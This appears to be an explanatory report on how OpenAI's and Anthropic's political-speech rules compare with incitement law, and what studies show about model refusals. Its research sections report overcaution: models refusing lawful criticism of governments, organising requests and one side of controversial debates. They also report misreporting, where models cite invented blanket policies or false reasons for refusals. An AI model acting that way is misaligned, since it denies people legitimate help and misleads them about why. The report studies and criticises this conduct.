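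## What do the companies' own rules say?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules would probably keep the accusation against the Syrian families out of the Station Road leaflet. They apply whether or not anyone is about to attack the families, and they also restrict some political work that no incitement law covers. Each company divides its rules between a behaviour document for its model and a usage policy for its customers.

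### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the company admits its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

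The model should approach questions objectively by default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it. A candidate can therefore request a one-sided speech, but if she asks a neutral question about rents, the model should not slant its answer to suit her party.

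The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found them similar in philosophy and practice, and noted that the "red-line principles" had not changed. In one of these, OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for targeted or scaled manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life. Newsroom America's summary of the changes does not mention political persuasion, extremism or hateful content, so the October 2025 rules on those subjects have probably survived, although a summary can miss a change of wording.

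### Persuasion aimed at particular people

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) prohibited content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". This was a root rule, so a political consultancy building its own tool could not switch it off. Users could still get political content for a broad audience, whatever the party or topic. OpenAI gave several examples:

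- **A persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice:** The model should write it.
- **A letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor:** The model should decline, and can offer a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at him.
- **Posts that use economic anxieties to stir anti-government feeling among 18- to 25-year-olds in Britain:** The model should decline, and can offer posts about the economy for everyone.
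- **A 41-year-old father who leans towards Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind:** The model should give him relevant information and the general case for the other side, without tailoring the persuasion to him.

Refusing the father is the hardest to justify, because he wants someone to challenge his own views. OpenAI's reason was that anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. That loophole is real, but the larger persuasion experiments suggest that tailoring a message to its reader makes it little more persuasive, so closing the loophole may not achieve much.

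The rule also covered more than manipulation. One of the prohibited requests was for a letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, which could consist entirely of accurate facts and open argument. Another was for advice on how to turn Indian voters against their government, which every opposition candidate in India wants to do. OpenAI did not explain when an electorate counts as a demographic group.

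OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) had promised users freedom to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". The company justified its rule on targeting as a precaution while its models become more persuasive, and said it was looking for ways to allow more political content.

Incitement law has no equivalent to OpenAI's restriction on political messages tailored to particular groups, since a candidate may lawfully write to young voters about rent. The nearest legal rule is the EU's regulation on political advertising, which limits the personal data advertisers can use to choose an audience. OpenAI's restriction applied to the message, even if the user had no personal data about anyone.

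### Extremism and hatred

OpenAI's 2025 rule on extremism prohibited content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence". If a user asked for a pamphlet to recruit young people to ISIS, the model should decline but could explain how such pamphlets work. A disclaimer would not make the pamphlet acceptable. But a user who wanted to learn why propaganda is harmful could get a real example that called an ethnic group "parasites", as long as the model labelled and explained it. A history teacher could probably get an annotated RTLM extract on the same basis.

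OpenAI's rule resembles the UK's Terrorism Act but lacks that law's conditions about the speaker's state of mind and how people would understand the words. A model following the rule would refuse to write an article praising the PKK if the group's agenda counted as extremist, although an American acting independently may lawfully publish one. The rule did not define "extremist", so it was unclear whether a model should also refuse to write a tribute to the armed struggle against apartheid.

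OpenAI's rule on hatred prohibited slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability. OpenAI made an exception for educational and critical uses, and otherwise judged the words alone, regardless of how many people would read them. The closest legal parallel is the Strasbourg court's *Féret* judgment, but the judges in that case also considered the speaker, the election and the form of the leaflets.

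OpenAI's examples do not cover some policy proposals. In one, the model should refuse to list reasons for putting Christians in camps, because that would advocate interning people for their religion. In another, it should write a paragraph against "conversion therapy", because criticising a practice does not demean anyone. Neither example settles whether the model should help argue for Féret's proposal to give Belgians priority for jobs. The proposal would discriminate against foreigners, but a candidate could argue for it in sober language.

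If the Station Road candidate had written the leaflet herself, the model could probably still have corrected its grammar or translated it. OpenAI allowed this for a user's own text if the model added nothing harmful, because the user already had the material. That reason makes sense for spelling corrections but is less convincing for translation, which could give a hateful leaflet thousands of new readers.

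### When a user reveals what the text is for

Another root rule is closer to the law because it considers intent. OpenAI told its models to refuse to help a user who reveals an illicit purpose, even with information the models would give someone else. For example, the model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre for a user who simply asks, but refuse if the user says he wants to buy enough explosives to build it. The refusal withholds only school geometry, but OpenAI reasoned that helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

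Under this rule, a model would refuse to write a polite note about tonight's meeting place for a user whose friends are bringing petrol to burn down a hostel. The result would be similar under American law on facilitation.

When the purpose is unclear, the model should assume good intentions and comply unless another rule prevents it. It should never decide whether to refuse by asking users to explain their intent, though it could ask a question that would improve the draft.

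### OpenAI's ban on campaigning at scale

OpenAI's usage policy separately prohibits political campaigning. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines this as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban applies to everyone, whether or not they work for a campaign.

OpenAI lets a campaign use its models for research, internal memos, and speeches or talking points that a person will deliver. The campaign may not use them to create emails, text messages or social media posts at scale, to decide which voters get which message, or to run a public chatbot. Individually tailored messages are not allowed even if a person checks them before sending. OpenAI says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

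OpenAI has relied more heavily on this policy since April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would no longer test, before releasing a model, whether it could persuade or manipulate people. OpenAI would instead restrict political uses in its terms of service and monitor what customers did.

Monitoring can reveal deception that a model would have little reason to suspect from a single request. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a self-described expert community in Israel. Investigators started with AI-generated social media posts and found a website with copied and misattributed academic work, along with efforts to hide the operators' Russian origins. OpenAI banned the accounts, and the campaign seems to have reached few people.

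The persuasion experiments support the ban on campaign chatbots better than the ban on emails and posts. It also isn't clear what counts as "scaled". Suppose the council candidate asks for a leaflet about bus routes instead of refugees, and prints it for 2,000 homes. The model might write it because it addresses a broad audience. OpenAI could still treat it as prohibited campaigning and restrict her account, which would put her at a disadvantage to an opponent who can afford a copywriter.

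Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio is a rough legal parallel, but it covers only paid advertisements in those media. British candidates may still print as many leaflets as their spending limits allow.

### OpenAI's public consultation

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the company's rules, the Model Spec, with public opinion. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around limits on speech, including political content.

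OpenAI adopted some of the changes the results suggested, and postponed or rejected others. One reason it gave for caution was that participants had judged individual answers without necessarily considering "scaled targeted political persuasion". This is a fair point, because a letter that looks harmless on its own may be worrying if a campaign sends a million variations. But OpenAI could have described that risk to the participants and asked them again.

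The 80 per cent figure is also weaker support for the rules than it sounds. Participants did not review the Model Spec itself, and all of them had to be able to read English. OpenAI concedes that the model doing the ranking had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the text of the Model Spec.

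### Anthropic drops its general ban

Anthropic used to prohibit all lobbying and campaign content because it did not know how AI-generated material would affect democracy. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) ended that ban on 15 September 2025. Users had complained that the ban prevented legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. The company said it would instead restrict uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involved "voter and campaign targeting".

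As of late November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has no separate ban on targeting voters. A campaign can ask Claude for an honest leaflet for farmers and a different one for students, and send thousands of copies of each. Under its own rules, OpenAI could close the campaign's account for the same work.

Customers still may not use biometric data to infer people's political opinions, or build products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour by impairing their decisions. The wording on manipulative techniques is very close to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, but the EU bans these techniques only if they also cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

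Claude may still refuse to help with a use that the policy allows, because its behaviour also depends on Anthropic's constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution with the Model Spec because the constitution emphasises character and virtue more than rules of action. This approach can handle unforeseen cases, but it makes Claude's responses harder for users to predict.

### Inciting, facilitating and promoting

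Anthropic tells customers not to "incite, facilitate, or promote" violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour. Customers also may not facilitate or promote any act of violence or intimidation against people, animals or property. The Station Road leaflet would probably break the second rule, because it tells residents to make the families leave, which invites intimidation.

"Promote" covers more than "incite". A historian who argues that the suffragettes were right to smash windows is in some sense promoting violence against property, but isn't urging anyone to break a window today. American law protects that argument as advocacy. Under Anthropic's wording, the company would have to decide whether praising a past act promotes future ones.

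The policy also prohibits "material support" for organisations or individuals associated with extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour. The phrase comes from American terrorism law, where the government publishes a list of the groups covered. Anthropic's rule has no list, and "hateful behaviour" could cover many groups that no government calls terrorist.

Customers may not promote discriminatory practices based on characteristics including race, religion, national origin and caste. This rule is close to the French and Belgian offences of inciting discrimination, and is similarly hard to apply to political proposals. For example, supporters of racial quotas in university admissions see them as a remedy for discrimination, while opponents see them as discrimination. To apply the rule to a speech about quotas, a model would have to take a side, unless it treated arguing for a change in the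 law differently from telling an employer whom to reject.

### Political deception

Anthropic's rules on deception are more detailed, and most of them have clear legal parallels. Anthropic prohibits content that falsely appears to come from a candidate, official, election authority or news outlet, so Claude's users may not forge the mayor's letter about the library. They also may not use deception or intimidation to suppress turnout, which rules out the false polling date. Mass automated calls to voters must not hide that a machine made them. This rule would have applied to the calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice in New Hampshire.

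The ban on "false or misleading information" about candidates, parties and policies is much broader. South Africa's Constitutional Court allowed the text message saying President Zuma "stole your money", but an Anthropic employee could reasonably call it misleading. The company would then be applying a stricter standard than the court did to campaign speech, where voters expect some exaggeration.

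The impersonation rule exempts parody if the user clearly discloses that it is parody. Christopher Kohls labelled his imitation of Kamala Harris a parody, so it would probably qualify. A satirist who thinks a label ruins the joke would have to use another tool.

Anthropic also forbids customers to "encourage, glorify or facilitate" the disruption of electoral or civic processes. Calling on a crowd to stop officials counting votes would clearly break this rule. A speech praising campaigners who once shouted down a council meeting might also break it, because the policy does not define "civic processes" and its ban on glorifying disruption covers past events.

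Anthropic says it may tailor restrictions in contracts with some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. Its policy bars customers from identifying content for a government to censor, but it doesn't list which restrictions such a contract could change. Incitement law exists partly to protect people from officials, so a critic of the government has reason to want that list.

### Which laws the rules resemble

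The OpenAI entries marked 2025 come from the October 2025 Model Spec.

| Company rule | Nearest legal rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: political persuasion aimed at individuals or groups | None in incitement law; EU limits on advertising data | Restricts the message as well as the targeting |
| OpenAI, 2025: praise for violent extremism | UK Terrorism Act | Does not require intent, recklessness or a likely effect on readers |
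| OpenAI, 2025: demeaning protected groups | *Féret* | Ignores the speaker's status and the likelihood of harm |
| OpenAI, 2025: helping with a stated illicit purpose | US law on facilitation | Depends on what the user reveals |
| OpenAI: campaigning at scale | Britain's ban on political broadcast advertising | Also covers emails, texts and posts |
| Anthropic: promoting violence or hateful behaviour | European laws on hatred and glorifying terrorism | Leaves "hateful behaviour" undefined |
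| Anthropic: misleading political information | South Africa's Electoral Act | Goes beyond false statements of fact |
| Anthropic: deceiving people about voting | US state laws against misleading voters | Very similar |

None of these rules requires imminence, though the word appears in both companies' documents in connection with other dangers. OpenAI told its models to try to prevent imminent physical harm, such as a gas leak in the user's kitchen, and Anthropic reports cases where a child may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse.

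Dropping the imminence requirement makes sense for a call to burn down a hostel. It is harder to defend when a company also drops intent and likelihood and replaces "incite" with "promote" or "praise". Each change extends the rule to speech further from violence, and some of that speech is ordinary political argument.

### Objections to vague wording

OpenAI accepts that its Model Spec is "inherently underspecified". It gives the example of a rule that models should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which people could interpret in many ways. Developers also have little independent guidance on writing such documents, as Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*.

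Some vagueness is useful. If OpenAI prohibited campaigns from sending more than 500 messages, a consultant could open ten accounts and send 499 from each. Courts also work with broad words such as "hatred" and "intolerance", but they explain their decisions in public, so later speakers can see how a judge applied them to a real leaflet or song.

Worked examples are the part of a behaviour document most like such decisions. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples in the October 2026 Model Spec have answers that already follow from several principles, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do in difficult cases. Some of the older political examples have the same weakness, such as the request for an ISIS recruitment pamphlet, which almost anyone would expect a model to refuse. An example about a politely worded leaflet, with accurate figures, that demands the removal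 of refugees from a town would be far more informative.

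## How do models respond to political requests in practice?

When the Oversight Board tested models in March 2026, several refused far more requests to criticise Thailand's king than Britain's, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a rule that gives the Thai king more protection from criticism. Other researchers have measured how models handle controversial opinions, requests to organise people and election material. The refusal rates in these studies are not directly comparable, because each study used different requests and a different definition of refusal.

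### Flyers and poems about ten governments

The Board chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each place it picked four targets: a public office, a named leader, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. It then made seven requests about each target:

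- **Critical material:** a protest flyer and a satirical limerick.
- **Yes-or-no opinions:** whether the target had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it.
- **Violence:** an argument that violence against the target is justified, and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

The researchers sent every request five times, in English and from an Australian internet address:

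10 models × 10 places × 4 targets × 7 requests × 5 repeats = 14,000

Technical faults spoiled 476 of these, which left 13,524 responses. For critical material, the average refusal rates of 14 per cent for permissive places and 34 per cent for restrictive ones hide large differences between models. The Board gives both figures for eight of the ten:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
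|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |

Google's two models belong to the same generation, but only one treated the two groups of countries differently, so a company's general rules can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2 refused almost a quarter of the requests whichever country they concerned, which shows that a model can be too cautious without favouring repressive governments.

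The Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were about nine times as high for restrictive places, after allowing for differences between models, places and targets. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about three to 27.

The Board counted a flyer as a refusal if it praised the target or stayed neutral. The software that labelled the responses agreed with human reviewers on 97 per cent of a sample, so labelling mistakes are too rare to explain the gap. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, and one of the models tested, Llama, is Meta's. The Board says Meta had no role in the research, and the result for Llama was unfavourable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since the test.

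### Policies that don't exist

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four out of five requests for a flyer criticising Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. In one refusal, it cited a ban on political flyers about world leaders and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III, and none about the Thai king, the Saudi crown prince or China's president.

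Gemini 3 Pro's refusals also cited a general policy against criticising heads of state, but the model wrote every flyer the Board requested about the leaders of the US, the UK, Japan, Chile, Taiwan and Turkey. Its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté when it refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia.

A false explanation can do more harm than a refusal with no explanation. A user who believes that the model never criticises leaders has no reason to suspect that it would have helped criticise a different leader.

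### Concern for the user's safety

Some refusals mentioned danger to the people involved. That reason is more plausible than it first seems, because the Board's flyer request placed the protest in the country concerned. Someone who hands out a flyer against the king in Bangkok may go to prison for years, so a warning would be sensible. The Board's own example of the harm is a group in Brisbane that wants to demonstrate against events in China or Saudi Arabia, but its request didn't quite test that case, because people holding a flyer in Brisbane face much less risk.

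Refusing is still a poor way to protect anyone. Protesters in Bangkok are probably better informed about their own law than the model is, and if the concern is their safety, the model can write the flyer and mention the penalty.

Concern about risk also distorted some of the models' opinions. They declined to give an opinion 41 per cent of the time, whichever group of countries the request concerned. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Of the 232 answers advising against protest in restrictive places, 57 per cent mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12 per cent for permissive places. Danger is a reason not to protest, but it doesn't weaken the protesters' complaint, and a user who gets a one-word "no" can't tell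 whether the model means that protesting is too dangerous or that the complaint is weak.

Concern for protesters is unlikely to be the main explanation for the behaviour of DeepSeek's models, because all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's responses on China were favourable to the Chinese authorities.

### Do local laws cause the refusals?

The Board found an association between restrictive laws and refusals, but two places don't fit the pattern well. Taiwan protects political criticism, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other places with permissive laws. Turkey prosecutes people who insult its president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about Erdoğan that they were asked for.

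A model that had only learned which countries punish criticism would have done the reverse. The models may instead have learned from their training text that certain subjects are delicate, and Taiwan often appears in that text alongside China. The Board thinks such weak associations might explain some differences, and that later training probably explains the more consistent ones. It also notes that the developers tell users not to break local laws, a rule that could have influenced how they trained their models.

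A study of outputs can't separate these causes. The five restrictive countries also differ from the others in more than their speech laws, since Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classes all five as "not free".

### The same request with a different country

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the country named in a request. Its requests came from an "ordinary citizen" and covered 18 policies, such as pension reform. Only the place names and the word for the government changed between versions. One version might mention Chengdu and Xi'an, another Paris and Toulouse, and a third two invented towns.

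The requests also varied in what the citizen wanted. In half of them, he asked for help organising other people for a peaceful and lawful protest, petition, boycott, sit-in, strike or public meeting. In the rest, he wanted to write an opinion piece or do similar work alone. Half of all the requests supported the government's policy and half opposed it. In total, there were 216 political requests for each model.

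| Refusal rate by developers' country | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in invented towns | Organising others | Expressing an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |

The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. Kimi wrote a practical plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels instead. Refusal rates were similar for foreign and invented places, so naming a real country did not cause most of the refusals.

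American models also treated China differently. Going by Liu and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash together refused at least 64 of the 144 requests (44 per cent) to organise something in China. They refused almost nothing else. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and GPT-4o was already old when the researchers tested it.

These results don't show that Chinese models are more restrictive about politics in general. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues found that the gap between Chinese and American models was larger on political subjects than on other harmful requests, but this difference could easily have arisen by chance. It disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

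### Organising people and criticising the government

The Chinese models often refused requests to organise people, even in support of the government. They refused 23.6 per cent of requests to express support for a policy and 53.7 per cent of requests to organise people in favour of it. For requests opposing the policy, the figures were 41.7 and 65.7 per cent. On average, asking to organise people raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points, while opposing the government raised it by 15.

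Earlier research on Chinese social media by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors similarly tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The effect of organising varied between companies, raising Doubao's refusal rate by 49 points but making almost no difference to DeepSeek's.

The researchers also tried non-political events, such as a charity book drive for a library. Organising one raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by only 8 points, which suggests that the politics mattered as well. This comparison is much less certain than the main result because it used only twelve non-political requests.

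The models refused some opinion requests even though they could tell criticism from organising. When the researchers asked DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi to label the requests instead of carrying them out, the models correctly labelled 95 per cent of the opinion requests as not mobilising anyone. They had still refused about a fifth of those requests.

Incitement law also becomes stricter as words get closer to action, but only when the action is unlawful or harmful, and a petition about pensions is neither. In *Baldassi*, the Strasbourg court protected people who urged shoppers to join a boycott, which is one of the activities in this experiment. Refusing requests simply because they involve organising would therefore restrict political activity that the law protects.

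Liu and colleagues compared responses to the same request within each model, so a model's general caution can't explain the difference between China and France. They can't tell whether regulation, training text or a company's fears caused that difference. They also counted blocks by a provider's filters as refusals, whereas the Board had switched off the cloud providers' filters. Some of the Chinese refusals may therefore come from filters rather than the model.

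### Answers that leave something out

The language of the request changed how the Chinese models declined. About 2 per cent of their political answers were partial or heavily qualified in English, compared with 23 per cent in Chinese. Outright refusals also depended much less on which country the request concerned when it was written in Chinese. The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and those about foreign democracies fell from 62 percentage points in English to 18 in Chinese. If partial answers count as failures to help, the Chinese-language gap rises to 32 points.

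Liu and colleagues counted partial answers as compliance in their main results. This is reasonable if the user gets something useful, but it makes a model that only partly answers every request look more open than one that refuses a few outright.

Omissions are harder to detect than refusals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in the UN's six official languages. The study treated a missing detail as a possible omission if most other models mentioned it, such as the accusations of genocide against Joseph Stalin. Models usually either refused or left things out, and seldom did both for the same subject. Omissions and refusals were most common for figures from the model provider's own country.

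Agreement among models is an imperfect standard, because they may all make the same mistake or omit the same fact. The models in that study date from 2024, and the developers have replaced most of them. But the method could catch a flaw that a count of refusals would miss, such as a campaign biography that leaves out a candidate's criminal conviction.

### Arguments for violence

The Board's two requests about violence were the closest to the speech that incitement law covers. On average, models refused them more than 90 per cent of the time, for both permissive and restrictive countries. American law protects much of what the models refused. Under the Brandenburg test, for example, a state usually can't punish an essay arguing that people would be justified in overthrowing a government by force.

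Two models refused these requests less often, Gemini 3 Flash at 72 per cent and Grok 4 Fast at 73 per cent. Gemini justified violence in 46 per cent of its responses to the first request, drawing on ideas such as the right to revolution and tyrannicide. Grok was more likely to joke, and wrote 35 per cent of the violent limericks.

The Board counted a reply as a refusal if it said that violence can never be justified. Such a reply does not make the argument the user wanted, but it does tell him what is wrong with the idea, so the 90 per cent figure includes some disagreement as well as refusals to engage. Refusing to write the limericks is harder to defend, because even oblique or cartoonish violence, such as somebody hitting the finance minister with a frying pan, would have counted as compliance.

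Developers have a better reason to be cautious about the essays, because many of the targets were real people in office, and a persuasive argument for attacking one of them could reach someone willing to act on it. That reason doesn't apply to an essay on whether the plot to kill Hitler was justified. The Board didn't test historical or fictional targets, so its results can't show whether models reject every argument for political violence or mainly those about living leaders.

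### Controversial opinions in 2024 and 2025

The earliest of these measurements came from the Future of Free Speech, where Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama collected the policies of six chatbot companies in January 2024 and compared them with the UN Covenant. None of the companies specified precisely which groups its hate speech rules protected or what harm the rules were meant to prevent.

They then gave five chatbots 28 requests on subjects such as abortion and transgender athletes. Ten were for the arguments people make for a view, and eighteen were for a Facebook post defending one. The chatbots refused 41 per cent of the requests on average. Claude supplied all ten sets of arguments but none of the posts.

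The refusals often favoured one side. Four of the five chatbots would write a post in favour of letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments, but none would write one against it, although 69 per cent of Americans in a 2023 poll said athletes should compete according to their birth gender. The same four defended legal abortion, but none would argue for banning it.

OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only one of the 28 requests as breaking the company's policies, but ChatGPT refused eight. So the policies, at least as the tool applied them, don't explain most of ChatGPT's refusals.

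For the 2025 version, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 64 requests each, including 40 for Facebook posts. The table shows how many each model answered.

| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All requests | Same company in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
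| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | Not tested |

Only the Chinese models refused to set out arguments, and all of those refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre or Taiwan. Google and Anthropic improved sharply, but the set of requests also changed, so the gains can't be measured exactly. The researchers sent each request only once. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models in the table.

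Both tests would have found more refusals under a stricter standard, because they counted an answer as compliance even if it used more words to attack the requested view than to explain it. In 2024, for example, the chatbot Pi used 55 words to present the case against transgender women competing and 92 to rebut it.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also ranked the companies' "free-speech culture", using 27 questions about their policies, training, transparency and answers. xAI came first with 65 per cent of the possible points, and Alibaba last with 22 per cent. xAI also scored highest for its terms and policies, though it was the only company with no policy on hate speech or disinformation. That score makes sense as a measure of how much a company permits, but it is a weaker measure of predictability, because users can't check a refusal against a policy if the company has none.

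Models did not reliably answer more requests when their company's written rules scored higher. Anthropic's terms had the second-best score, but Claude answered fewer requests than any other model except Qwen. Mistral's terms scored well below Anthropic's, but its model answered 95 per cent of requests.

The think tank campaigns for free expression, and its staff chose the topics by consensus. Its figures are good evidence that models declined lawful requests about mainstream disputes. They can't show how models respond to a leaflet like the one about Station Road, because the researchers deliberately left out anything that could create legal liability.

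### Refusals that change without notice

A model's refusal rate can also change between releases. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly asked models in the summer of 2025 to copy out Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the time and GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent. DeepSeek refused about 2.5 per cent of the time overall, but about 31 per cent on subjects that are sensitive in China.

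These rates are low because copying an encyclopaedia is a mild request, so we can infer little from them about campaign speeches. But tracking them over time revealed two changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages on abortion, just as Texas legislators were passing a bill against abortion pills.

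The timing is only weak evidence. Each topic had at most ten pages, so a few refusals could change the rate a lot, and GPT-5 showed no similar rise on Israel. The researchers call their explanations speculation. When they repeated some requests 100 times, GPT-4.1 refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular checks. Testing a request only once can therefore fail to show that a model usually refuses it.

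The study also gives a reason to doubt the models' explanations. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70 per cent of its refusals, including its refusal to copy a page on China's persecution of the Uyghurs, but it copied more than 380 longer articles. OpenAI has since replaced both GPT models.

### Anthropic's election tests

The studies above mostly looked for refusals of requests that a model could reasonably accept, but a developer must also check that its model declines the requests it should. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test with 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. A response counted as appropriate if the model declined a harmful request or complied with a legitimate one.

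Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 per cent of the time, or about one mistake in 600. Including both requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should answer is a strength, because a model that refused everything would score only 50 per cent.

Anthropic wrote the policy, chose the requests and judged the answers, so the test measures whether Claude follows Anthropic's rules, not whether those rules are good. The almost perfect scores also suggest that few of the requests were hard to judge. The result is compatible with the Board's findings, because a flyer against the Saudi crown prince is not election material and the Board tested earlier versions of Claude.

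The models did less well in longer conversations that imitated covert influence campaigns, with fake personas and invented content. Opus responded appropriately 94 per cent of the time and Sonnet 90 per cent. People running such a campaign can split the work into requests that each look innocent, which makes them harder to judge.

Anthropic separately measured whether its models treat opposing political views with equal care. A model would score badly if it wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other. Opus scored 95 per cent and Sonnet 96 per cent. Anthropic has published the method and data for this test, so outsiders can repeat it. For the 600 election requests, its announcement gives only general descriptions and a few examples, so readers can't tell whether any was as difficult as South Africa's dispute over the Zuma text message. Anthropic has released newer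 models since it published these scores in April 2026.

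## Which country's rules should a model used worldwide follow?

A student in Brisbane asks a model for a flyer mocking Thailand's king. The model belongs to an American company, and she reaches it through an app from Singapore. She can lawfully hand out the flyer in Brisbane, although somebody who did the same in Bangkok could go to prison. The developer has to decide whether Thai law should affect what she gets, and it has four main options:

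1. **The US test everywhere:** The model writes whatever American law would protect, wherever the user is.
2. **The strictest law everywhere:** The model declines anything that is illegal in any country where it operates.
3. **Each country's law for its own users:** A user in Bangkok gets Thai rules, and a user in Brisbane gets Australian ones.
4. **A human rights baseline with local exceptions:** The model follows the UN Covenant everywhere. The company adds a national restriction only inside that country, and keeps it narrow.

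| Request | US test | Strictest law | Local law | Baseline with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyer mocking the Thai king, user in Brisbane | Write | Refuse | Write | Write |
| Same flyer, user in Bangkok | Write | Refuse | Refuse | Write, unless Thailand forces a local block |
| Leaflet denying the Holocaust, user in Berlin | Write | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Same leaflet, user in Chicago | Write | Refuse | Write | Refuse if it stirs up hatred |

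A developer could still decline any of these requests for its own reasons, such as accuracy.

### One rule for everybody

Using the US test everywhere would help critics in Bangkok and Istanbul as much as critics in Boston. It would also mean that company employees would not have to judge whether a foreign law was fair.

A company that applied American law everywhere would ignore decisions that other democracies made carefully. Germany's parliament banned Holocaust denial and its Constitutional Court reviewed the ban, so a firm in San Francisco needs a better reason to disregard it than a preference for American law. The First Amendment also would not protect the company in a German court. A Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop repeating a false claim about a campaign group and threatened it with fines under German law.

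Following the strictest law everywhere has worse results. If *Pᵢ* is the set of texts that are lawful in country *i*, the model could write only the texts in

P = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

Adding a country to the list can shrink *P* but never enlarge it. Any government could therefore stop the model from discussing a subject anywhere in the world by passing a law.

Some countries' laws also conflict. Cyprus punishes people who deny the Armenian genocide, while Turkish prosecutors have charged writers who affirmed it, so a model that obeyed both countries could not say whether the genocide happened.

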